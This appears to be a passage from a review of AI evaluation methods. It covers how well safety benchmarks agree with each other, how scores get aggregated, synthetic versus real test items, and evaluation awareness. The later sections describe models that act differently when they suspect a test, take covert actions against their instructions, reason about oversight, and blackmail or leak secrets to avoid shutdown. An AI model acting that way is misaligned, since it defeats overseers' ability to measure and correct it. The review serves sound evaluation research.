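Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four on which scores depended on following the answer format. The prompt for one of these, bAbI, specified a one-word reply, although 52 of its 1,000 items needed a two-word answer. On those 52 items, 47 of the models scored zero. They then calculated Spearman's ρ between the model rankings for every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks.

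Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed consistently, but safety benchmarks often did not. Within the refusal, safety detection and bias labels, many pairs of benchmarks had a correlation (ρ) that was near zero or negative. The average ρ between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. This gap was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so old and weak models do not explain it.

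Capability benchmarks had poor discriminant validity, however. With summarisation excluded, the average agreement between benchmarks with different capability labels was within 0.01 of that between benchmarks with the same label. A ranking on a reasoning benchmark is therefore weak evidence about reasoning in particular. The choice of models may partly explain this, because the open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and a very small model is likely to do worse than a very large one on almost any test of ability. Rankings on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks might differ more among models of similar strength.

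The researchers also compared answers to individual items on the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong marks. They used the simple model from the discussion of hierarchical methods, in which the chance of success depends on a system's ability minus an item's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the model twice to 80% of the results:

- once with a single ability per system for both benchmarks;
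- once with a separate ability per system for each benchmark.

They then predicted the remaining 20% and measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. If two benchmarks measure the same ability, using a separate ability for each should hardly improve the predictions.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
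|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

The last row is useful for comparison. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so benchmarks that use harmful requests and benchmarks that use harmless ones tend to rank models in opposite orders (average ρ = −0.42). Allowing separate abilities helps about half as much for safety benchmarks with the same label as it does for these opposed pairs. The item-level results therefore support the rankings, although the statistical model assumes that each benchmark measures a single ability, which is doubtful for some of them.

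### Effects of format and design

Some of the agreement comes from the way benchmarks are built. Desai and colleagues compared gender and racial bias scores across bias benchmarks. The average correlation (ρ) between a single benchmark's gender and race scores was 0.72 higher than the average between different benchmarks' scores for the same type of bias. If gender and racial bias were distinct properties that the benchmarks measured well, scores for the same type of bias should have agreed better.

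A second analysis covered reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. Using a language model as a judge predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than having the same label did. However, the analysis can barely separate the effect of format from that of the property measured, because all but one of the refusal benchmarks use a judge and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks does. The exception, a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, grouped with other multiple-choice tests, which supports an effect of format, but a single benchmark is not enough to establish one.

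Inspecting a benchmark's items can explain an unexpected ranking. Accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ agreed better with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with an average absolute ρ that was 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one kind of BBQ question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may hold a stereotype or may have reasoned badly, and the accuracy score does not distinguish the two.

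Knowledge may also lower a model's score on the fairness test in another benchmark, DecodingTrust. Models use a person's age, sex, race and education to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000, and lose marks if their predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about real inequality may predict larger differences and get a worse score.

BBQ-accuracy matters because developers rely on it. In the recent model releases Desai and colleagues checked, it was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6.

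### Four agent-safety benchmarks and Kendall's W

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four agent safety benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for a user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. ODCV-Bench puts an agent under pressure to reach a target and records whether it breaks ethical, legal or safety rules to do so. The table shows results for five of the models, and higher percentages mean less safe behaviour.

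| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92% | 42% | 16% |

To summarise the agreement between all four rankings, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W. Each of m benchmarks ranks n models from 1 to n. The analyst adds up the ranks of each model and calculates S, the sum of the squared distances between these totals and their average. Then, without ties,

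W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

If all the rankings are identical, the totals are as far apart as possible and W is 1. If every model has the same total, W is 0. Unrelated rankings do not give 0 on average, because some models get better totals by luck. W is linked to the average ρ over all pairs of rankings by

W = (1 + (m − 1) × average ρ) / m,

so an average ρ of zero gives W = 1/m, which is 0.25 for four benchmarks. Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94), slightly below what chance would produce. By this formula it corresponds to an average ρ of −0.2.

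The sample is too small to prove that the rankings are unrelated. Llama 4 Maverick could not complete AgentHarm, so W covers 11 models. With four benchmarks, W must exceed about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level, which corresponds to an average ρ of about 0.28. Weaker agreement would usually go undetected.

Two of the rankings also barely distinguish the models. On InjecAgent, ten of the 11 models tied at 0%. On AgentHarm, ten scored between 4% and 20% on 50 tasks, and many of their intervals overlap. For example, the interval for GPT-5.4 is 1% to 13%, and the interval for Kimi K2.5, in tenth place, is 11% to 33%. Much of the order among these ten could be due to chance, which lowers agreement between benchmarks even if they measure the same thing.

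The low W depends heavily on AgentDojo. The rounded published scores give a W of 0.19 with the usual correction for ties. Without AgentDojo, W rises to 0.57, compared with a chance average of 0.33 for three benchmarks. Nearly all of the agreement among the remaining three benchmarks comes from Grok 4.20, which came last on all three. Among the other ten models, the AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench rankings are almost unrelated.

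The disagreement between AgentDojo and InjecAgent most needs explaining, since both test prompt injection. Attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always succeeded on one benchmark and never on the other. InjecAgent had only 50 cases, but chance cannot explain a difference this large. Li and colleagues consider the AgentDojo results genuine because models ranked similarly in its four best-covered workspaces, such as banking and travel. But a fault in the setup or scoring would recur in every workspace, so the similar rankings are evidence of reliability, not validity. The two benchmarks use different attacks, and to find the cause, an evaluator would have to try each benchmark's attacks in the other benchmark's environment.

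### Stable benchmarks that rank models differently

Benchmarks can also disagree for reasons other than small samples of items. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on R-Judge, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and AgentDojo. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what other agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Only five models completed AgentDojo, but 18 completed the other three. The table gives the ranks of four models, where 1 is the safest. The R-Judge ranks are based on specificity, the share of harmless records that a model labels safe.

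| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Mistral-Large | 14 | 9 | joint 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 17 | 1 |

The rank agreement was 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Yet each benchmark was very consistent internally, with a split-half reliability of at least 0.96 after Spearman–Brown correction to full length. Given reliabilities of 0.99 for R-Judge specificity and 0.96 for AgentHarm, two tests of the same property should agree at about 0.97. With 18 models, the observed 0.02 has a 95% interval of very roughly −0.5 to 0.5, well below 0.97. The choice of items therefore cannot explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues ran each model once on each benchmark, so their figures don't include variation between runs.

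The study also shows that results from a small set of models can easily mislead. Across the first seven models, the rank correlation (ρ) between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64, which suggested that models better at spotting risks were worse at refusing harmful tasks. This apparent trade-off disappeared when the set grew to 18 models. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a ρ of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

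Llama-3.1-8B's safety scores depend heavily on the scoring rule. AgentHarm counts a harmful task as safe if the agent tries it and fails, so a weak model can rank first without refusing anything. On InjecAgent, only 116 of Llama-3.1-8B's 300 answers were valid, and it resisted the attack in 32% of those. Counting the invalid answers as successful attacks would lower its score to 12%, and counting them as safe would raise it to 74%.

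### General capability in safety scores

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a general capability score. If models do better on a safety benchmark simply because they are more capable, capability is a confounder, and a developer can improve the score without making models safer in the intended sense. The paper's title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

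The later studies found a less uniform pattern. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour agreed more closely with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety properties. However, the difference in average absolute ρ was only 0.04, and the direction of the correlation with capability varied. More capable models scored much worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. This is built into the design of WMDP, one of the unsafe behaviour benchmarks, because it measures knowledge that could help someone make weapons, and a model that knows more counts as less safe.

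Wang and colleagues found that the link to capability can depend on how one benchmark is scored. They compared three scores from the same R-Judge answers with results on the knowledge tests MMLU and GPQA:

| R-Judge score | Rank agreement with MMLU | Rank agreement with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Specificity | 0.16 | 0.07 |

R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model finds with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, while specificity is the success rate on safe records only. An evaluator could therefore report that R-Judge results correlate closely with capability or hardly at all, depending on the score used.

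A model can also get a fairly high F1 by answering "unsafe" every time. If a share π of the records is unsafe, its F1 is 2π/(1 + π), which is 0.69 for R-Judge, where π is 0.527. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than this, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records somewhat. Under balanced accuracy, always answering "unsafe" would score 0.5, the same as guessing.

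The scores that Wang and colleagues list for the 18 models give a rank agreement with GPQA of about 0.3 for InjecAgent and 0.1 for AgentHarm, so neither benchmark is close to being a knowledge test. But MMLU and GPQA do not measure skill with tools, so agent-safety scores could still correlate with a capability that these comparisons miss.

A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate with capability, because a model that understands a situation better may also be better at recognising danger. A fairer check is to compare models of similar capability. Wang and colleagues did this with fictional scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone or leak secrets. Among models with similarly high scores on MMLU and GPQA, o3-mini avoided both in 99% of decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. These differences must come from something those tests don't measure.

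### Poor measurement or several properties

Safety benchmarks may disagree because some of them measure badly, or because "safety" covers several independent properties. In the second case, good benchmarks should disagree, and it would be wrong to reject a benchmark because it fails to predict the results of another.

The opposite rankings for refusal and over-refusal fit the second explanation, because researchers designed over-refusal benchmarks to catch a fault that refusal benchmarks reward. Much of the disagreement between agent-safety benchmarks fits it too. Resisting a hidden instruction in an email, declining a user's harmful request and judging another agent's conduct are different tasks, and Wang and colleagues expected their benchmarks to disagree. Desai and colleagues do not treat low agreement among safety benchmarks as proof of poor construction. They cite the Apgar score for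 newborns, which adds up five signs that need not correlate. The conflict between AgentDojo and InjecAgent is harder to explain this way, because both are supposed to measure resistance to prompt injection.

To find out why two benchmarks of the same property disagree, an evaluator can first check the split-half reliability of each, because a benchmark whose halves disagree cannot agree well with any other. If reliability is high, the evaluator can follow Campbell and Fiske and test each property in more than one format. If two refusal benchmarks disagree only when one is multiple-choice and the other is not, the format explains the disagreement, but if they disagree in every format, they probably define refusal differently.

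Another check is whether a benchmark predicts related behaviour in a separate test. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests that they combined with three published jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training). To remove the influence of knowledge, they calculated how far each model's rank on each test was above or below the rank predicted by its MMLU and GPQA results, then correlated these differences. The correlation was 0.72 across 19 models. Between AgentHarm and the blackmail scenarios, it was only 0.13. AgentHarm therefore seems to measure willingness to help with harmful requests, but there is little sign that it measures good conduct in general.

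Resampling whole developers, to allow for similarities between models from the same company, gave the 0.72 a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Two models had no AgentHarm result, and if both had scored as very safe, the interval would include zero. Both tests also use OpenAI language models as judges, which could make their results agree more, although a different judge for the jailbreak test gave nearly the same scores.

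Testing a model before and after a controlled change would be more convincing than correlating scores across existing models. If a developer trains a model only to resist prompt injection, its scores should improve on every valid test of prompt injection and stay roughly the same on tests of bias. An improvement on one injection test but not another would show that the training or the test is specific to one style of attack. None of the three 2026 studies included this experiment, and each relied on models that differ in many ways.

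The most useful comparison would be between benchmark scores and harm in real use, especially since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Li and colleagues found no such validation for the 40 agent-safety benchmarks they reviewed. Without it, an evaluator can show that two benchmarks measure different things, but not which matters more for a particular deployment.

### Averages over many benchmarks

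Many leaderboards avoid the choice by averaging. An average reduces random error if its benchmarks measure the same property. If they measure different properties, the result depends on which benchmarks are included and how much each one counts. Suppose three models take three capability benchmarks, and the evaluator then adds a test of refusing harmful requests:

| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge | Coding | Average of three | Refusal | Average of four |
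|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 78% | 76% | 78% | 40% | 68.5% |
| B | 74% | 75% | 73% | 74% | 90% | 78% |
| C | 70% | 72% | 71% | 71% | 85% | 74.5% |

Adding the new benchmark moves A from first place to last and puts B first. Even with equal weights, the refusal test has great influence because its scores are 50 points apart, while the models differ by at most 10 points on the other benchmarks. B leads whenever refusal counts for more than about 7% of the average. The evaluator would have to add ten more capability benchmarks with similar results before A came first again. The evaluator might then describe the set as broader, although the added ones would mostly repeat the old ones.

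Averaging ranks instead of scores removes the effect of the wide spread. A then has an average rank of 1.5 and B one of 1.75, so A keeps the lead even with the refusal test included. But average ranks depend on which other models are compared. Suppose two weak models are added that come last on the three capability benchmarks but score 50% and 60% on refusal, ahead of A. A falls to fifth on refusal and its average rank worsens to 2, while B's stays at 1.75. B now leads, although neither A's scores nor B's have changed.

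In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Zhang and Hardt treated tasks as voters and models as candidates, and examined seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more a benchmark's tasks disagreed about the order of the models, the more its overall ranking shifted after changes that should not matter, such as adding an irrelevant model. If model A beats model B on every task, A has the higher average score under any set of weights, but if the tasks disagree, the order depends on the weights. An evaluator can therefore get a stable overall ranking by choosing tasks that measure much the same thing, but the benchmark will then cover less.

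Real safety scores are just as sensitive. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues tested on three benchmarks, o3-mini has the highest plain average of R-Judge specificity, InjecAgent and AgentHarm scores, at 0.87, followed by Amazon's Nova-Lite at 0.86. If the average uses balanced accuracy for R-Judge instead, Nova-Lite leads by 0.81 to 0.80. Which model ranks first therefore depends on the R-Judge metric, but the gaps are too small to show that either model is safer.

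In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recommend reporting capability, robustness of behaviour and the developer's disclosures separately instead of merging them into one safety score. Readers can then weight the results according to their own needs. For example, a company whose agent reads email from strangers needs to know above all how well the agent resists prompt injection, and a high score for refusing harmful requests does not make up for a low score on prompt injection.

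## Synthetic and real test items

Ideally, evaluators would predict how a system will do in real use by testing it on items taken from real use, but there are seldom enough of them. The main experiments in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* used ten programs with at least 50 publicly reported bugs, all in three of the programs. The programs probably had other bugs, but evaluators cannot score a fuzzer on bugs that nobody has identified. Usable records of people working with coding agents are also scarcer than they look. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) started with more than 6,000 recorded sessions and ended up with 718 opening requests that set a programming task in the user's own words. Such requests do not come with a correct solution or with tests that could check one.

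Synthetic items are made for the test by a program, a template or a model. They are cheap to produce, test makers usually know the right answers, and a fresh batch can replace items that developers have become familiar with. But synthetic items may be easier than real ones, or hard for different reasons. If they are easier by a similar margin for every system, scores will be too high but the ranking will still be right, whereas the ranking can also be wrong if they suit some systems better than others.

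### Four sources of known bugs

LAVA, a tool from 2016, automatically inserts bugs into a program. It runs the program on a sample input and tracks where each byte goes, looking for bytes that the program hardly uses and that can be changed without altering what it does. At a point in the code that the sample input reached, LAVA adds a check that makes the program corrupt its own memory if those bytes equal a certain four-byte number. It then confirms that a suitable input triggers the bug and that ordinary inputs do not. Evaluators therefore know that a fuzzer can find every bug, but the bugs all lie on paths that the sample input took.

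Magma uses real bugs from older versions of programs, reinserted by hand into newer versions with extra code that signals when an input triggers one. This manual work keeps the collection small.

Zhang, Patterson and colleagues (2022) automated the undoing of fixes in *FixReverter*. They studied the fixes for 814 publicly reported vulnerabilities and found that three recurring patterns covered 170 of them. In the most common pattern, a programmer adds a line that stops a function early if a value is missing or invalid. The FixReverter tool searches a program for checks of this form and removes or loosens them if an analysis of the code suggests that a crash could follow. It does this whether or not the check was added to fix an actual bug.

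Mutants are the simplest kind of synthetic bug. Each mutant is a copy of a program with one small change, such as a deleted line or a "less than" sign changed to "less than or equal to". A tool can generate thousands of them from any program. Researchers mostly use mutants to grade sets of tests by counting how many mutants make at least one test fail.

### Where injected and real bugs lie

*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* compared how hard injected and real bugs are to find. The study ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets, 16 from a bug-finding competition called Rode0day and four from LAVA-M, a popular set of programs with LAVA bugs. The experiments took more than 80 years of processor time, and the longest runs lasted 28 days. Several fuzzers, including AFL, found most of the LAVA-M bugs within two hours, but none of the eight found any of the 50 real bugs.

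The setup explains part of this failure. Seventeen of the real bugs were in tcpdump, a program that analyses network traffic, and the faulty code runs only with options that the experiments did not use. Most of the real bugs also damage memory without causing a visible crash unless a memory checker is running, and the researchers had left the checker off because the synthetic LAVA bugs crash without it. In a later experiment on `file`, a program that identifies file types, improved versions of two fuzzers found three of the four known bugs, but only occasionally and never more than one in a 24-hour run.

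The rest of the explanation is the location of the bugs. The researchers defined a program's "main path" as the connections between pieces of code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. In the three programs with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 injected bugs were at most one step from the main path. All the injected bugs in `file` were that close, but two of its real bugs lay behind at least two functions that were not on the main path. In the database program SQLite, the inputs that trigger 14 known bugs run through 10,454 blocks of code, 3,507 of which no fuzzer reached in any experiment. Distance matters because reaching new code becomes exponentially harder as a run goes on.

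The real bugs were not a random sample either. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had tested `file` for years, so the bugs that remained were probably the ones that are hard to find. In a program that nobody has fuzzed, real bugs might be much closer to the main path.

Fuzzers can also find injected bugs with tricks that help less with real ones. In the 24-hour experiments, AFL found 15 of 861 injected bugs without help. When the researchers gave it a list of the constants in the program's code, it found 655, because the list contained the numbers that LAVA's checks compare with the input. A newer version of LAVA makes its bugs depend on several input values at once, for instance by requiring x × y − z to equal a certain number. Some fuzzers got around this by setting x and y to zero, which leaves only z to match.

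QSYM, a fuzzer that works out which input would satisfy a condition in the code, found the most injected bugs on 10 of the 16 Rode0day programs. No fuzzer found a real bug, so there was no ranking on real bugs to compare this with, and QSYM's lead may or may not carry over to them. The experiment is strong evidence that LAVA's bugs are too easy, but it does not show that rankings on injected bugs are wrong.

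FixReverter's bugs vary more in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues injected 7,910 of them into ten programs and ran five fuzzers three times each for 24 hours.

| Stage | Injected bugs | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Injected | 7,910 | 100% |
| A fuzzer reached the changed code | 1,927 | 24% |
| An input met the condition that the removed check had guarded against | 638 | 8% |
| The bug caused a crash on its own | 219 | 3% |

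All five fuzzers found 91 of the 219 bugs, and another 42 were found by only one fuzzer. AFL++ found the most bugs (146) and FairFuzz the fewest (108), counted as the sum of the medians for each program. A further 221 crashes happened only when several injected bugs acted together, which would rarely occur in a program with a normal number of bugs.

FixReverter can put bugs far from any path that a sample input takes, but it can't guarantee that they can cause a crash. Nobody knows how many of the other 7,691 could, so a fuzzer that misses one may not have failed. The three patterns also cover only about a fifth of the vulnerabilities that Zhang and colleagues studied, so bugs based on them don't show how well a fuzzer finds the other kinds.

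### Mutants and the size of a test suite

The best-known evidence in favour of synthetic bugs comes from research on mutants. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues collected 357 real bugs from five Java programs. They found that test sets that detected more mutants also tended to detect more of the real bugs, even after accounting for how much of the code they ran. For 73% of the real bugs, tests that exposed the bug also detected additional mutants.

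Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) questioned the strength of this link in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* Larger sets of tests detect more mutants and more real bugs. Suppose that sets of 10 tests detect 40% of mutants and 20% of real bugs, while sets of 100 tests detect 80% and 60%. The two rates are then correlated across all sets, even if sets that detect more mutants are no better at detecting real bugs than other sets of the same size. When Papadakis and colleagues held size constant, the correlations were weak. Still, the sets that detected the most mutants found significantly more real bugs than random sets of the same size, so mutants remain useful for improving tests.

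Comparisons between AI models can mislead in the same way if the models differ widely in strength. High rank agreement between synthetic and real items across such models is little evidence that both kinds of item would rank two similarly strong models in the same order.

### Templates and model-written items

Researchers can write templates by hand and generate test items from them automatically. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. Models did worse when only the numbers changed, and adding a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer cut scores by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

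The effect of new numbers has simpler explanations than a weakness in reasoning. Models may have seen the original problems in training, and some of the new numbers may make the arithmetic harder. The effect of the irrelevant clause is better evidence of such a weakness, but the models tested date from 2024 or earlier. Qiu's results for the same benchmark imply that 50 versions of one problem can't replace 50 separate problems.

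Synthetic programming tasks can be easier or harder than real ones, depending on how their makers produce the bugs. *BugPilot* (2025) reports that bugs a language model inserts on instruction are typically far simpler than real ones. The paper also collected bugs that an agent introduced by accident while adding features to a project. These were the hardest of the synthetic bugs it compared, and programmers often introduce bugs the same way.

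*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) takes an approach like FixReverter's, training models on reversed fixes so that they learn to introduce similar bugs. All the models tested solved fewer of the resulting synthetic tasks on the first attempt than of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. This doesn't show that the synthetic tasks are harder than real work, because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks and some models have seen the solutions. Models can also rank differently on two equally difficult sets of items.

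When language models write whole questions, many of the questions can be near-duplicates. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), a study in which models assess each other, models generated 420 questions. One of the researchers judged 38% of the reasoning and logic questions redundant, compared with 2% of the creative ones. Error bars for such a set have to account for near-duplicates, as they do for other groups of related items.

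The answer key can be wrong as well. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examines model-written tasks for conversational agents. Each task has a description, a policy and an expected behaviour. Three language models judged whether these parts were consistent, and a human annotator rated 50 tasks. Agreement ranged from 0.32 to 0.67 on a form of Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Automatic checks can therefore help filter generated tasks but cannot fully replace a person.

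### Rankings on synthetic and real items

Some recent studies have ranked the same systems on both synthetic and real items. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested systems that search a collection of documents and pass the best passages to a language model, which writes the answer. For each of four collections, the study compared about 100 questions written by people with 100 written by GPT-4o.

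The first experiment used the same language model throughout and compared four search settings, such as passing one passage or ten to the model. The synthetic and human questions ranked the settings similarly. When answers were scored by word overlap with a reference answer, the average τ across the collections was 0.67 or 0.84, depending on the overlap measure. With four systems, τ is 0.67 when the two rankings differ by a single swap between neighbours. The second experiment kept the search settings fixed and compared up to five language models. The synthetic and human questions often ranked the models differently, and in some cases τ was negative.

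The two experiments may have differed because the search settings have a large and consistent effect. Passing on more passages helped on both kinds of question, so almost any set of questions would have shown it. Comparisons between models may depend more on details such as the style of the questions and reference answers. Van Elburg and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's style favoured certain models, but they had only four or five systems, too few to test whether the disagreement was due to chance.

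The synthetic questions were also too easy. Most were more specific than the human ones, and the best-matching passage was usually enough to answer them. For most of the human questions, systems that received just one passage did clearly worse. An evaluator who used only the synthetic questions would have underestimated how much searching real questions require.

*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in search engines. The test collection had 51 real queries, 18 written by GPT-4 and 13 by an older model, T5. Systems generally scored higher on the synthetic queries, but their rankings on synthetic and real data had a moderate to high correlation. The choice of judge affected scores more than the origin of the query. On NDCG, a measure of search quality from 0 to 1, scores were about 0.21 higher when GPT-4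 rather than people judged the results, and 0.06 higher when GPT-4 had written the query.

Rahmani and colleagues also report that GPT-4's queries and judgements favoured systems built on GPT models, but the evidence is mixed. With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-based systems had a small extra advantage on one of the two quality measures but no significant one on the other, NDCG. The researchers did not include a test in their statistical model of whether GPT-4's queries gave those systems an extra advantage, and 18 queries are too few to tell by comparing scores.

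RealSWE makes the wording of existing coding tasks more realistic without changing the code or tests. Kim and colleagues found that 88% of real users' requests to coding agents only name the problem or add a little context, compared with 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. They took 381 tasks from these two benchmarks, removed the kinds of information that users usually leave out, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite the rest in a casual style.

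| Model | Original wording | Realistic wording | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | 3 | 4 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | 4 | 2 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | 6 | 6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | 7 | 7 |

Every model scored lower than on the original wording, by 6.4 points on average, but the two rankings were closely correlated (ρ = 0.89). The three models that changed places had scored within a point of each other on the original wording. Wang's formula gives a standard error of about 2.6 points for the gap between two such models on 381 items with one answer per item, so the changes in rank could easily be due to chance.

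The lower scores are harder to dismiss, but some may not reflect failures a user would notice. Stating the desired behaviour raised success on bug fixes by 8 points, while adding steps to reproduce the bug made no measurable difference. If a short request leaves out something the tests require, an agent can fail by making a reasonable guess that a real user would have accepted or corrected in the next message.

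In all three studies, systems performed better on synthetic or unrealistically detailed items than on realistic ones. Large differences between systems mostly held across both kinds of item, but small differences often did not. The studies cover only a few kinds of task, but they support using synthetic items to find big improvements more than using them to choose between systems with similar performance.

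### Tests that models recognise

Some safety tests can only use constructed situations. To find out whether an agent would blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, an evaluator can't wait for it to happen in a real company. But a constructed situation may look artificial. Suppose an agent opens a mailbox with six emails, one announcing its shutdown and another revealing a secret about the manager responsible. A real mailbox would be full of irrelevant messages. A model that notices the difference may conclude that it is being tested and change its behaviour as a result. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness".

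The resulting error can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it classifies as real and 1% of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 99% of test scenarios correctly, the evaluator will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 1.1%. If it misclassifies 5% of real situations as tests, it will misbehave in more than 9% of real situations.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) examined covert actions, in which a model secretly works against its instructions. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), which reviews such work, models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test, and removing such reasoning could increase covert actions. The removal experiments are better evidence than the correlation alone that suspecting a test reduces covert actions, because models might mention tests more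 often in scenarios where they would behave well anyway.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how recognisable OpenAI's tests are. It compared test runs of GPT-5.2 with real ChatGPT conversations in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each record and decided whether it came from a test. Two automatic monitors searched GPT-5.2's reasoning, one for statements that it was being tested and the other for "metagaming", or reasoning about the oversight process.

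| Measure | Tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the record as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Model reasons that it is being tested | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| Model reasons about the oversight process | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% |

The second row covers only alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as its developers intend. The monitor detected no such statements in capability tests.

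The tests in the first row included SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real software projects, so an item taken from real work can still look like a test. The separate copy relied mainly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. But it had been asked to look for a test, and a model working on a task may never check whether the task is one.

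*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from deployment prompts using the model's internal activity. At each model's best layer, the AUC was above 0.7 (0.5 is chance). The models therefore represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but it could be a difference in style that doesn't affect their behavior.

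Developers can also track how often a model's output mentions that it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the Beam model's rate in safety tests with its rate on deployment prompts. The rates were similar except on a test of jailbreaks. A high rate suggests that a test is unrealistic, but according to the report, a low rate does not show that the model is unaware of being tested.

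To make a test less recognisable, an evaluator needs to know whether the task or the software around it reveals that it is a test. For its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute took tasks from its own staff's use of the coding agent Claude Code and reran them in its testing software. If a model recognises a test even when the task is real, the software is probably responsible, and the evaluator can improve it. Tasks are harder to disguise because many safety tests involve high-stakes work that nobody gives to models yet, which a well-informed model can reasonably treat as evidence of a test.

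### Tests built from real usage

Williams and colleagues test new models on real conversations instead of invented scenarios. They take a random sample of conversations with an earlier model, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and let the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then count how often the new replies contain each kind of misbehaviour. This gives a forecast of misbehaviour rates that the developer can check after release. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying information removed, from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data.

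Simulated conversations looked much more like real use than the older tests did. On all three measures of evaluation awareness, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

When a large change occurred, meaning that a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the simulation predicted the right direction in 84% of cases. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that had caused misbehaviour. On the categories that both methods cover, the simulation was right 92% of the time and Challenging Prompts 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Both methods used real items, but only the simulation sampled them at random.

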